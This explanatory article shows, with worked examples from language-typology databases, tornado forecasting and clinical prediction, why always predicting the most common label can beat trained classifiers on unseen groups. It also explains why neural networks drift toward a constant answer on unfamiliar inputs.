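# Why predicting the most common label can beat trained models on groups they have never seen

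## What is the majority baseline, and what is a test on unseen groups?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then assigns labels to new cases. To test one, researchers normally hold back some labelled cases, run the classifier on them and count the correct answers. That count means little on its own, so they compare it with the score of a simple rule that any useful classifier should beat.

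Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a language has a grammatical trait found in 5% of the world's languages, using inputs such as the language's location and its other grammatical properties. The researcher trains a classifier on languages from many families and tests it on a family with no members in the training data. The trait also occurs in 5% of that family's languages. A rule that ignores the inputs and always answers "no" is right for 95% of the family's languages, but it finds none of the languages with the trait, which are presumably the ones the researcher cares about.

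This rule, called the majority baseline, ignores the input and always gives the label most common in the training data. *Metrics and scoring*, a chapter in the manual of the popular Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists it among several "dummy" rules and recommends a comparison with them as a sanity check. Other dummy rules guess at random. If 5% of languages have a trait, a coin toss is right half the time, and a rule that randomly says "yes" for one language in twenty is right 90.5% of the time. The majority baseline always says "no" and is right 95% of the time, so it is the hardest of these to beat on accuracy.

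The baseline's answer comes from the training data and is fixed before anyone looks at the test family. If 60% of that family had the trait, the baseline would still answer "no" every time and be right for only 40% of its members.

A non-majority item is a test case whose correct answer is not the most common label, so the majority baseline always gets it wrong. A departure is a prediction that differs from the majority label. A classifier that makes no departures ties with the baseline, and one that makes departures loses to it only if they introduce more errors than they correct.

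A trained classifier does receive the input, but it can still answer from how common a label was in training. That habit is a frequency shortcut. The alternative is to learn the underlying structure, meaning the relation between inputs and labels that also holds in groups outside the training data. (In computer vision "frequency shortcut" means something else, a small set of image frequencies in the Fourier domain that suffices for classification, as in the work of Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*)

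### What the scores measure

In this example, the test family has 200 languages, 10 of which have the trait. The table compares the majority baseline with two imaginary classifiers. "Positive" means a prediction that the language has the trait.

| | Majority baseline | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (has the trait, prediction "yes") | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| False positives (lacks it, prediction "yes") | 0 | 12 | 2 |
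| False negatives (has it, prediction "no") | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| True negatives (lacks it, prediction "no") | 190 | 178 | 188 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% | 97% |
| Precision | undefined | 25% | 75% |
| Recall | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Accuracy is the share of all the classifier's answers that are right. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of languages with the trait that get a "yes", and the false positive rate is the share of languages without the trait that get a "yes".

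Classifier A departs from the baseline's prediction 16 times. Four of those predictions are right and twelve are wrong, so it gets eight fewer correct answers than the baseline, even though it finds four languages that the baseline misses. Classifier B departs only eight times, is right in six of them, and gets four more correct answers than the baseline.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are reasonably high. In counts it is

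F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. Macro F1 is the average over labels: compute F1 once with "yes" as the positive label, once with "no", and take the mean. Rare and common labels then have equal weight. For the majority baseline F1 is 0 on "yes" and 0.97 on "no", hence 0.49. By this measure Classifier A beats the baseline, and by accuracy it loses. Neither verdict is a mistake, since the two scores put a different price on a false alarm.

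The baseline never predicts "yes", so its precision is zero divided by zero, and software has to assign a value by convention. F1 is also undefined for the trait when no language in a family has it and the classifier correctly never predicts it. In that case, scikit-learn gives an F1 of 0 on the trait by default, even though every answer is right. There are also two versions of macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the labels, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the labels first and then combines the two averages, which would give Classifier A 0.64 instead of 0.63. The difference is small here, but a paper should state which version it uses.

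A related score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the recall on each label. With two labels, any rule that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, however uneven the split between them. Classifier A scores 67% and Classifier B 79%.

Some targets are numbers instead of labels, such as how many days a patient stays in hospital or how strongly a gene responds to a drug. For these, the counterpart of the majority baseline is the mean baseline, which always predicts the training average. A common score for numerical predictions is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average of the *test* cases, and negative for anything worse. On a new group, the training average and the test average can differ, so the mean baseline itself can score below zero. If patients in the training hospitals stay five days on average, and three patients at a new hospital stay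 six, seven and eight days, the mean baseline gets an R² of −6. A model with a negative R² may therefore still beat the mean baseline, so the researcher has to compare their scores on the same test cases.

### Where the language data come from

Linguistic typology is the study of how languages differ in structure. A typological feature is one structural property, such as the order of subject, object and verb. Each language has one of a fixed set of values for each feature. Two public databases hold most of the features that matter for prediction experiments.

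The older of the two is the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), first published as a book in 2005. WALS Online (2013) describes it as the work of 55 authors, who drew mainly on published grammars. Each chapter maps one feature or a few related ones, from sound systems to word order. *Introduction*, by the editors Comrie, Dryer and colleagues, counts 2,662 languages that appear on at least one map. An average map has only about 400 of them, and 262 languages appear on only one. Authors chose their own languages, although the editors asked them to include a common core of 100 where they could. The editors also admit that chapters by different authors sometimes disagree, for example on whether a language has grammatical case. Some of the answers treated as correct when training a classifier on WALS are therefore in doubt.

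Grambank's contributors instead work on one language at a time, filling in the same questionnaire of 195 features, again from published grammars. All the features are yes-or-no questions except six about word order. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) reports 2,467 language varieties from 215 families, plus 101 isolates, which are languages with no known relatives. Grambank is missing 24% of its possible entries, compared with 84% for WALS.

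With gaps of that size, "rare feature" can mean either a feature with a rare value, which is a label that few languages have, or a feature with few entries in the database. WALS's two maps on sign languages, for example, cover far fewer languages than the rest because linguists began to compare sign languages only recently, but this doesn't show how evenly the values on those maps are divided. A shortage of entries makes any feature harder to learn. The subject here is predicting rare values, which give the majority baseline its high score.

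The word "skewed" can cause the same confusion. A feature is skewed when one value is very common and others are rare. *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task* (2020), which describes a competition to predict WALS features, instead uses the word for the whole database, because some features have entries for almost every language and others for very few.

Word order shows that a feature can have plenty of entries and rare values as well. Dryer, in *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, classifies 1,376 languages:

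| Dominant order | Languages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–object–verb (as in Japanese) | 564 | 41.0% |
| Subject–verb–object (as in English) | 488 | 35.5% |
| No dominant order | 189 | 13.7% |
| Verb–subject–object | 95 | 6.9% |
| Verb–object–subject | 25 | 1.8% |
| Object–verb–subject | 11 | 0.8% |
| Object–subject–verb | 4 | 0.3% |

The name "majority baseline" is slightly misleading here, because the most common word order, subject–object–verb, occurs in well under half of the languages. Always predicting it would be wrong more often than right, so the baseline is weak on this feature. It is very strong on a trait that only 5% of languages have, because always predicting that the trait is absent would be right 95% of the time.

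### Random splits and splits by group

To test a classifier, a researcher divides the data into a training part and a test part. The simplest way is a random split, which shuffles all the languages and sets aside, say, a tenth for testing. Spanish may then be in the test part while French, Italian and Portuguese are in the training part. The classifier can do well on Spanish without learning how grammatical properties relate to each other, because it only has to recognise a Romance language and predict the same labels as for the related languages.

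A group cue is an input that reveals which group a case belongs to and predicts the label only through that. Geographical coordinates are often group cues, and so is a scanner's characteristic noise in a medical image. Group cues can improve a classifier's score under a random split. Holding out whole groups removes most of this advantage, because the classifier has no earlier members of the new group to copy. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* gives the example of patients who each contribute several samples. If the aim is to predict for new patients, every sample in the test part must come from a patient who is absent from the training part. Repeating the test with a different group left out each time ensures that every group is tested.

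*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test datasets, describes this more generally. It treats all the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or wildlife cameras. In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, and only the domains' shares of the data change. An unseen group is a whole family, site or category with no members in the training data. A hospital that supplied 1% of the training images and all of the test images is therefore not an unseen group, although it is badly under-represented in training.

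Even this is not strict enough for languages, because neighbouring languages borrow from each other. Several languages of the Balkans place the definite article after the noun, and *Modeling Language Variation and Universals* (Ponti, O'Horan and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to proximity rather than common ancestry. The *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task* therefore held out six genera on six continents, including Mayan and Nilotic (a genus is a group of fairly close relatives, usually smaller than a family). It also removed from training every language spoken within 1,000 kilometres of the test languages in those genera. Holding out a genus is still less strict than holding out a family, because more distant relatives can remain in training.

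A random split gives the training and test sets roughly the same proportion of each label. Splitting by language family can make those proportions very different when a label is rare. In an example from Ponti and colleagues, click sounds are widespread in the Khoisan languages of southern Africa and extremely rare elsewhere. Holding out the Khoisan languages removes nearly all the positive examples from the training data, so the majority baseline predicts "no clicks" for exactly the languages where that is usually wrong. Software can try to balance the labels while keeping each group whole, but it cannot balance a trait that is almost confined to one group.

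### Three ways a new group can differ

Machine-learning researchers call any difference between training and test data a distribution shift. Write X for the inputs and Y for the labels. The probability of seeing a given input together with a given label factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of an input given the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which of these probabilities changes.

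**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but it looks unlike any photograph in the training set.

**Label shift** is a change in the proportions of the labels, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose that in every hospital, 80% of patients with some infection have a fever, and so do 10% of patients without it. A feverish patient has about a 30% chance of having the infection in a hospital where 5% of patients have it, and about a 77% chance in a hospital where 30% do. The best guess for a feverish patient is therefore "no" in the first hospital and "yes" in the second. Label shift changes P(Y | X) too, but only because P(Y) changed.

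In the remaining case, called **concept shift** or concept drift, the relation between input and label changes. Some definitions also require that the inputs keep their old distribution, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that P(Y | X) change. Comrie and colleagues describe a linguistic example, though they don't use the term. In Eurasia, the vast majority of languages that place the object before the verb also place the adjective before the noun. Outside Eurasia, such languages more often place the adjective after the noun. Linguists once took the Eurasian pattern to be normal for object-before-verb languages everywhere. A classifier trained only on Eurasian languages would learn the same false rule, and testing it on a random split of those languages would seem to confirm the rule.

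## When does always giving the commonest answer beat a trained model?

Take a feature with two labels, one common and one rare, and a test group in which a share p of the cases have the rare value. The majority baseline's accuracy is then 1 − p. A trained model with recall r and false positive rate f gains rp over the baseline and gives up f(1 − p):

accuracy = (1 − p) + rp − f(1 − p).

With two labels, every departure is a prediction of the rare value. The term rp is the share of cases where a departure is right, and f(1 − p) is the share where one is wrong. So the model beats the baseline only if more than half of its departures are right. Rearranged, the condition is

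r / f > (1 − p) / p.

The left side is the rate at which the model predicts the rare value when it is present, divided by the rate at which it predicts it when it is absent. If half the cases have the value, the model beats always giving the most common answer when this ratio is above 1. If 5% have it, the ratio must exceed 19, and if 1% have it, the ratio must exceed 99.

Suppose 50 languages out of 1,000 have a trait, and a model does somewhat worse on unseen groups than on groups it trained on:

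| | Known groups | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (r) | 60% | 40% |
| False positive rate (f) | 2% | 4% |
| Departures that are right | 30 | 20 |
| Departures that are wrong | 19 | 38 |
| Accuracy of the model | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy of the majority baseline | 95% | 95% |

The rise in false positives lowers the model's accuracy more than the drop in recall does. If recall had fallen to 40% and the false positive rate had stayed at 2%, the model would have scored 95.1%, still above the 95% from always giving the most common answer. With recall still at 60% and the false positive rate doubled to 4%, it would have scored only 94.2%. There are 19 times as many languages without the trait as with it, so a one-point rise in the false positive rate lowers accuracy as much as a 19-point drop in recall. Even a model that identified every language with the trait would score below 95% if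 it mislabelled more than 5.3% of the others.

Here p is the share in the test group, which may differ from the share in training. Under pure label shift, r and f stay the same when p changes. In a family where 10% of the languages have the trait, the model in the right-hand column would then narrowly beat always giving the most common answer, with 90.4% accuracy against 90%. In a family where no language has the trait, every departure from the most common answer would be an error.

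Always giving the most common answer beat a weather forecaster long before anyone trained a classifier. In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether there would be tornadoes in each of 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that he made 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 were for tornadoes. Of those 100, 28 were right. Tornadoes also occurred on 23 occasions when he had forecast none, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct and required no study of the weather. Compared with that rule, Finley's 100 tornado forecasts gained 28 correct answers and lost 72.

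Finley was not guessing, though. He forecast a tornado on 55% of the occasions when one occurred and on 2.6% of the others, a ratio of 21 to 1. Tornadoes were so rare that he needed 54 to 1. In one part of the season he did beat the constant forecast: eight of his ten tornado forecasts for eight-hour periods in May were right, and he scored 98.6% where "no tornado" would have scored 97.5%. Ten departures are too few to show that he had improved. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed a different score for such forecasts, which works out as r − f. A constant forecast gets 0 on it and Finley gets 0.52. (It is balanced accuracy on another scale.)

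Clinical psychologists later adopted the same standard for diagnostic tests. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rates alone, meaning how common each diagnosis is. They found most tests of the time hard or impossible to judge, partly because researchers almost never reported the base rates.

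### More than two labels

With more than two labels the condition is looser, because a wrong departure costs nothing if the majority label was wrong too. Suppose a model predicts subject–verb–object for a language whose real order is verb–subject–object. The baseline would have predicted subject–object–verb, which is no better. The gain in accuracy over the baseline is

P(departure, and the prediction is right) − P(departure, and the majority label was right).

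Suppose a model departs from the most common answer 100 times. The model is right in 30 of those cases, the most common answer is right in 20, and both are wrong in 50. The model gets ten more cases right than the most common answer does, even though 70 of its departures are wrong.

When a trained model wrongly predicts something other than the most common value, the mistake does the least harm on features like word order, where the most common value is itself wrong for 59% of languages. It does much more harm on a skewed feature. If one value covers 95% of languages, the model's wrong prediction will usually have replaced a right answer, however many rare values share the other 5%.

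### Why a good ranking is not enough

Most classifiers compute a score for each case and predict the rare value when the score passes some cut-off. The scores can rank the cases very well even when no cut-off gives good predictions. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen rare case scores higher than a randomly chosen common one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

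Suppose a model ranks 1,000 languages by how likely they are to have a trait that 50 of them have. All 50 are spread evenly through the top 200, so about one in four of those languages has the trait. The AUC is 0.92, which most researchers would be happy with. But wherever the researcher puts the cut-off within the top 200, about three in four "yes" predictions are wrong. Predicting "yes" for the whole top 200 finds every language with the trait but is only 85% accurate. Predicting "no" for every language, as the baseline does, is the most accurate option at 95%. The ranking is still useful, since a linguist who wants to study the trait can read 200 grammars instead of 1,000.

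The most accurate possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, always picks the label with the highest probability given the input, as *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) explains. With two labels, it predicts the rare one only when that label's probability is above one half. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) notes that this cut-off minimizes the plain error rate, but uses other criteria because the two kinds of error are not equally serious on imbalanced data. In the ranking example, the probability of "yes" never gets much above 25%, so "no" is the best guess for every language, including the 50 where it is wrong.

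Even fairly strong evidence for a rare class can leave the common class as the best guess. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) gives an example with a single numerical input and a rare class that makes up 1% of cases. The rare cases follow a standard normal distribution, and the common ones follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but many more extreme values. The most accurate classifier never predicts the rare class until the centres of the two distributions are about 8.7 units apart. At a distance of 8, a case at the centre of the rare class has only a 45% chance of belonging to it, because common cases still outnumber rare ones there. The extreme values of the Cauchy distribution make this example unusually harsh. If both classes were normal with the same spread, the rare class would always be likelier in some region, though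 that region might be so far out that it contained hardly any cases.

A tie with the majority baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing. The model may have learned the correct probabilities, but none may be high enough to change its prediction from the most common label. A model that has correct probabilities for the test group and always predicts the most likely label can lose to the baseline only by chance in a small sample. When a model loses by a clear margin, either it overestimates the probability of rare values in that group or someone has deliberately made it more likely to predict them. Researchers often do the latter, either by giving rare cases more weight in training or by adding synthetic ones with a method called SMOTE. Fraiman and Fraiman note that both amount to changing the class weights.

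Whether it is worth losing some accuracy depends on what the errors cost. Medical researchers make this explicit with a score called net benefit. *Intercontinental validation of a clinical prediction model*, which tests predictions of death after a hip fracture on Israeli patients, gives a formula equivalent to

net benefit = rp − f(1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

where t is the risk at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating them. At t = 50% the last factor is 1, and net benefit equals the accuracy gain over the majority baseline. At t = 10% a false alarm costs only a ninth of what a correct alarm is worth. The model that scored 93.2% on unseen groups would then have a net benefit of 0.016, compared with 0 for treating nobody and −0.056 for treating everybody. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts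 a classifier as clinically valuable only if it beats both of those defaults, and this one does.

False alarms can also be the more harmful error. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* recounts that General William Hazen ended Finley's forecasts in 1887 because of a belief that a tornado forecast would eventually do more harm than the tornado.

### When whole families share a trait

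One reason recall might fall and false positives might rise on an unseen group is that related cases resemble each other. For example, among 1,000 languages in 50 families of 20, a trait might occur in every language of three families and in no others. Sixty languages would then have the trait, so the majority baseline would be 94% accurate.

A model trained with a group cue that identifies each language's family scores 100% under a random split that holds out a tenth of the languages, where a typical test language has about 17 relatives in the training data. If the researcher instead holds out one whole family at a time, the cue is useless. A model that then falls back on the most common label is right about 47 families and wrong about three, so it ties with the baseline at 94%.

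Suppose the model also has each language's location, and gives a held-out family the label of the nearest family in training. One of the three families with the trait is nearest to another with the trait, so the model gets its 20 languages right. But two families without the trait are also nearest to one that has it, so the model gets their 40 languages wrong. Accuracy falls from 94% to 92%.

A gap of two percentage points on 1,000 languages is not solid evidence, because the model gets each family right or wrong as a whole. Its 60 departures from the baseline amount to three decisions, one right and two wrong. If the location cue had recovered one more family, the model would have tied with the baseline. If it had recovered all three, the model would have scored 96% and beaten it.

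Real features can come close to this. In *A Probabilistic Generative Model of Linguistic Typology*, Bjerva, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) tried to predict WALS features for held-out branches of related languages. One feature concerns nasal vowels in West Africa, and one of its values, no contrast between nasal and oral vowels, occurs mainly in Niger-Congo languages. They write that predicting this value correctly for a Niger-Congo language is "virtually impossible" without training data from the branch, although even a few labels from the branch help greatly.

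### Galton's problem

The statistician Francis Galton raised the same difficulty about human cultures in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented data to the Royal Anthropological Institute on marriage and descent in 350 cultures. Tylor had found that these customs correlated with measures of social complexity, and he inferred that societies generally shift from maternal to paternal descent as they become more complex. Galton objected that cultures can also be alike because one borrowed from another or because both inherited a custom from a common ancestor. Ten cultures that inherited the same two customs together are not ten independent pieces of evidence that one custom leads to the other. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

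Relatedness between cases need not bias an average or a correlation, as some researchers point out, but it makes the estimate less precise than one from the same number of unrelated cases. Significance tests that ignore this produce too many false discoveries.

Careful sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The anthropologist George Murdock sorted some 1,200 peoples into about 200 clusters of close relatives. He and Douglas White, also an anthropologist, then built a standard sample of 186 cultures, but still found patches of three to ten similar societies in it. By a crude rule of thumb, the 186 cultures count as between 58 and 107 independent ones, depending on the custom being studied.

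The problem also affects searches for rules that link one grammatical feature to another. In *Uncovering Probabilistic Implications in Typological Knowledge Bases*, Bjerva, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) looked for such rules in WALS without using information about which languages are related, because genuine rules should hold across families. But if each language counts separately, a coincidence in the history of one large family can look like a rule. The researchers also dropped values found in fewer than 10% of languages, because they thought any result for those values would probably be inconclusive.

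### How many independent cases there are

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For n cases in groups of m,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)c),

where c is the within-group correlation. This is the share of all the variation that lies between groups: 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they are identical. For 1,000 languages in families of 20 the formula gives:

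| Within-group correlation (c) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 50 |

The trait found in three whole families belongs in the last row. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients. If all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one.

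The denominator of the formula is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to work out how many more students a trial needs when it assigns teaching methods to whole seminar groups instead of individual students. It reports that most within-group correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.20, but even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates a design effect of about 11 for groups of 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.01, so each group provides about as much information as 91 independent people.

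Adding languages from the same families soon stops helping. At c = 0.5, the effective sample size for 50 families stays below 100, no matter how many languages each family has.

The formula treats all members of a family as equally related, but Spanish is closer to Portuguese than to Hindi. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (Ané 2008) works out the effective sample size for cases on a family tree. Its examples are biological, but it mentions languages as another application. The model assumes that a trait changes at random along each branch and that each new branch starts from the value of its ancestor. For estimating the flower size of the common ancestor of 25 plant species, those species count as only 5.5 independent ones. A tree of 49 mammal species counts as 6.1. As in the simpler formula, the effective sample size has an upper limit, which here depends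 on the number and length of the oldest branches. *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (2018) describes the two extremes: n species count as n observations if they all split from the common ancestor at once and evolved separately, and as one if no time has passed since the split, because they are still identical.

These small numbers apply to estimates of an ancestral value and of differences between branches, but Ané proves that they do not apply to the relation between two traits that both change along the tree. Two sister species share a history until they split, so any difference between them arose afterwards. Each pair of sisters therefore gives new evidence about whether the two traits change together, and the estimate keeps getting more precise as the number of species grows.

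This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to learn underlying structure, but the training data must include changes in the trait's value. If all the languages in a family have the same value, comparing them doesn't show when that value changes. The trait shared by three whole families has this problem. Its 60 examples may reflect only three historical changes, which would leave two in the training data when one of those families is held out.

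### The cost of estimating from few cases

The majority baseline only has to learn which label is most common in the training data. If 94% of languages lack a trait, a modest number of language families is almost always enough to identify the most common label correctly, so the baseline has practically no estimation noise. A trained model has to estimate how likely the trait is for each kind of input, often from very few independent cases.

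Suppose 30% of language families in mountainous regions have a trait, and it is much rarer elsewhere. The training data contain three mountain families of 20 languages each, and languages in the same family always have the same label. For a new mountain family, the best guess is "no", which is right 70% of the time. But a model that predicts the more common label among the mountain languages in training will predict "yes" if two or three of those families have the trait. The chance of this is 21.6%, and the model is then right only 30% of the time. Averaged over the possible training sets, its accuracy on new mountain families is about 61%, nine points lower than always answering "no".

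The model's estimates are correct on average. Across many training sets, the trait would appear in 30% of the mountain languages, which is the true rate. But the 60 languages in the model's training set amount to only three independent cases. If all 60 were independent, the chance that more than half had the trait would be below one in a thousand. A standard classifier treats them as independent, so if 40 of the 60 have the trait, it will predict "yes" with unjustified confidence.

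Noise hurts the model so much here because "no" was already the best guess, so a noisy estimate can only move the model away from it. If the majority label is the best guess for every input, no model can be expected to beat the baseline, and a noisy one will do worse. If a rare label is the most likely one for some inputs, a model can gain on those, and it beats the baseline overall when these gains are larger than its losses from noise on all the other inputs. Usually, though, a rare label is the most likely one for only a few inputs.

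More inputs generally mean more noise, unless the number of cases grows too. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* measures this by the number of cases per input. Someone who uses 1,000 languages to predict one Grambank feature from the other 194 has about five languages per input. If those languages provide only as much evidence as 95 independent ones, there is about one case for every two inputs. The estimate of 95 is probably too low for features that often change within families, since comparisons between sister languages provide extra evidence, and it may be too high for a value that arose in a handful of families and then didn't change.

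## Why do neural networks drift towards an average answer on unfamiliar inputs?

On unfamiliar inputs, neural networks' predictions often become more alike and move towards one average answer. A noisy model errs in the other direction, and loses to the majority baseline because it departs from the most common label too often. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks on images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, and found that the average answer is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution.

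The optimal constant solution is the single output with the lowest average training loss when the input is ignored. A loss is a number for how bad a prediction is, and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. For N training cases with labels y₁ to y_N and a loss L,

optimal constant solution = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ).

The answer depends on the loss:

| Loss | What the network outputs | Optimal constant solution |
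|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each label | Each label's share of the training data |
| Squared error | A number | The training average |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | The centre and spread of a bell curve | The average and spread of all the training targets |

If 5% of the training languages have a trait, the constant prediction that minimizes cross-entropy is "5% yes, 95% no" for every language. The more likely label is then always "no", which matches the majority baseline. Under squared error, the best constant prediction is the mean baseline.

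### Measuring the drift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data. Some differences were artificial, such as noise in CIFAR-10's small photographs or blur in portraits. Others were natural, such as sketches in place of photographs. A few came close to unseen groups. In the two BREEDS datasets, the training and test photographs show the same classes but different subclasses, as if some dog breeds appeared only in training and others only in the test. The skin-lesion images used for training and testing came from patients in different countries, and the Amazon reviews came from different sets of users.

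To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a second, simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability this classifier gives to the label "test set" for the test inputs. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly.

They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant. For predicted probabilities they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

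D = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / C(y)],

where P(y) is the network's probability for label y and C(y) is the constant's. With ten equally common labels, a fully confident prediction is at a distance of 2.3, and a prediction of 10% for every label is at zero. As the out-of-distribution score rose, the distance fell. This held for three losses, for images and text, and for both convolutional networks (a standard design for images) and transformers (the design behind language models).

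The paper acknowledges weaknesses in both measures. A test set containing only one type of training image gets a high out-of-distribution score even if the network handles it well. The distances are comparable only between test sets with a similar mix of labels. The Amazon result deserves less weight because the researchers kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are usually less confident on inputs they misclassify, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant.

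When all labels are equally common, moving towards the constant answer is the same as becoming less confident. The classification results might therefore mean only that the network's outputs shrink towards zero. But in the networks that predict a bell curve, the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, which is evidence against this explanation because shrinking outputs would have made the spread smaller.

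### Why the signal fades

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers φ, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b (called biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function σ:

output of the layer = σ(Wφ + b).

The product Wφ carries information about the input. The constants b are the same for every input.

After training, each weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the training data mostly lie along them. For example, if a layer responds only to the first of two coordinates, the input (3, 0) passes through at full strength, but (0, 3), which has the same magnitude, produces nothing. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions the weights respond to, so Wφ, the product of the weights and the layer's input, is smaller for them. Each layer passes a weaker signal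 to the next, and the effect was strongest in the later layers.

The remaining output comes from the constants alone. The researchers calculated it by setting the signal near the end of the network to zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They did this for rotated handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and noisy CIFAR-10 images. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern.

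*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a similar explanation using a different argument. It writes a trained network's prediction as a sum of influences from its training examples. An input that shares few directions with those examples receives only "weak or ambiguous corrections" during training.

Kang and colleagues also proved some of this for simplified networks with two labels and no biases. If such a network fits its training data well, typical training inputs keep a strong signal in every layer. In very deep and wide networks, each layer responds to little more than one direction, so an input that misses this direction in any layer gets an output close to zero. The theorem doesn't establish how often unfamiliar inputs miss it, but the researchers suppose that they usually do, because the network was never trained on them.

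### Why the constants match the label proportions

Kang and colleagues proved that, in a network whose only bias is at the output, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training cases closest to being misclassified. If these borderline cases have the same label mix as the whole training set, the bias comes close to the optimal constant solution. This condition is doubtful when one label is rare, because cases with that label may well make up a larger share of the borderline cases than of the whole training set.

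Another possible explanation is the order in which networks learn. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks first learn the optimal constant solution, which is the best single output to give for every input, and only later begin to respond differently to different inputs.

Suppose 5% of languages have a trait. One language in ten has some other property, and 40% of those languages have the trait. A one-layer model starts by predicting 50% for every language. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error on the languages where its input is present, averaged over all the data. The constant term is present for every language, so it gets a push of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 towards "no". The weight on the property gets a push of only 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.01, also towards "no", even though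 languages with the property are more likely to have the trait. Training starts to make the property count as evidence for the trait only after the constant has brought the predictions below about 40%.

Rubruck and colleagues proved that deep networks without nonlinear functions first learn to give the same output for every input, provided the data have a certain symmetry. Bias terms are one cause, but convolutional networks without them showed the same effect on ordinary digit images, because whatever all the images have in common acts like a constant input. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved each class of digit to its own part of a larger image, which removed the similarity between classes.

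People also drifted towards an average answer. Ten participants spent three days learning which plants belong to which of eight planets. Early on, they were too ready to choose the plants that many planets share. A second group of 46 people learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

Two of the network experiments had skewed labels. The first used two digits, one twice as common as the other. In the second, the task was to recognise 40 facial attributes, some much more common than others. In both, the outputs moved towards the label proportions early in training, which temporarily puts rare labels at a disadvantage. These experiments concern familiar inputs, so they don't show that networks return to the same constant on unfamiliar ones. But they suggest that stopping training early, a common precaution when data are scarce, carries a risk because the network may not yet have moved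 far from the constant.

### When the drift leads to the majority label

The drift leads to the majority label only when some labels are more common than others in training, because otherwise the constant output favours none of them.

Suppose a network computes the log-odds of "yes" by adding a signal from the input to a constant that matches the label proportions. For a language that has the trait, the table shows how the predicted probability of "yes" changes as the signal fades. Both columns start at 95%.

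| Signal that remains | Trait in 50% of training languages | Trait in 5% of training languages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 75% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 25% | 68% | 19% |
| 0% | 50% | 5% |

As the signal fades, a network trained on balanced labels becomes less confident but still answers "yes" until the signal is completely gone, while one trained on skewed labels switches to "no" once more than half of the signal is gone. The same fading can therefore leave accuracy on a balanced feature unharmed but destroy recall on a rare value. It also removes false alarms, so a network that has drifted all the way to the average answer ties with the majority baseline.

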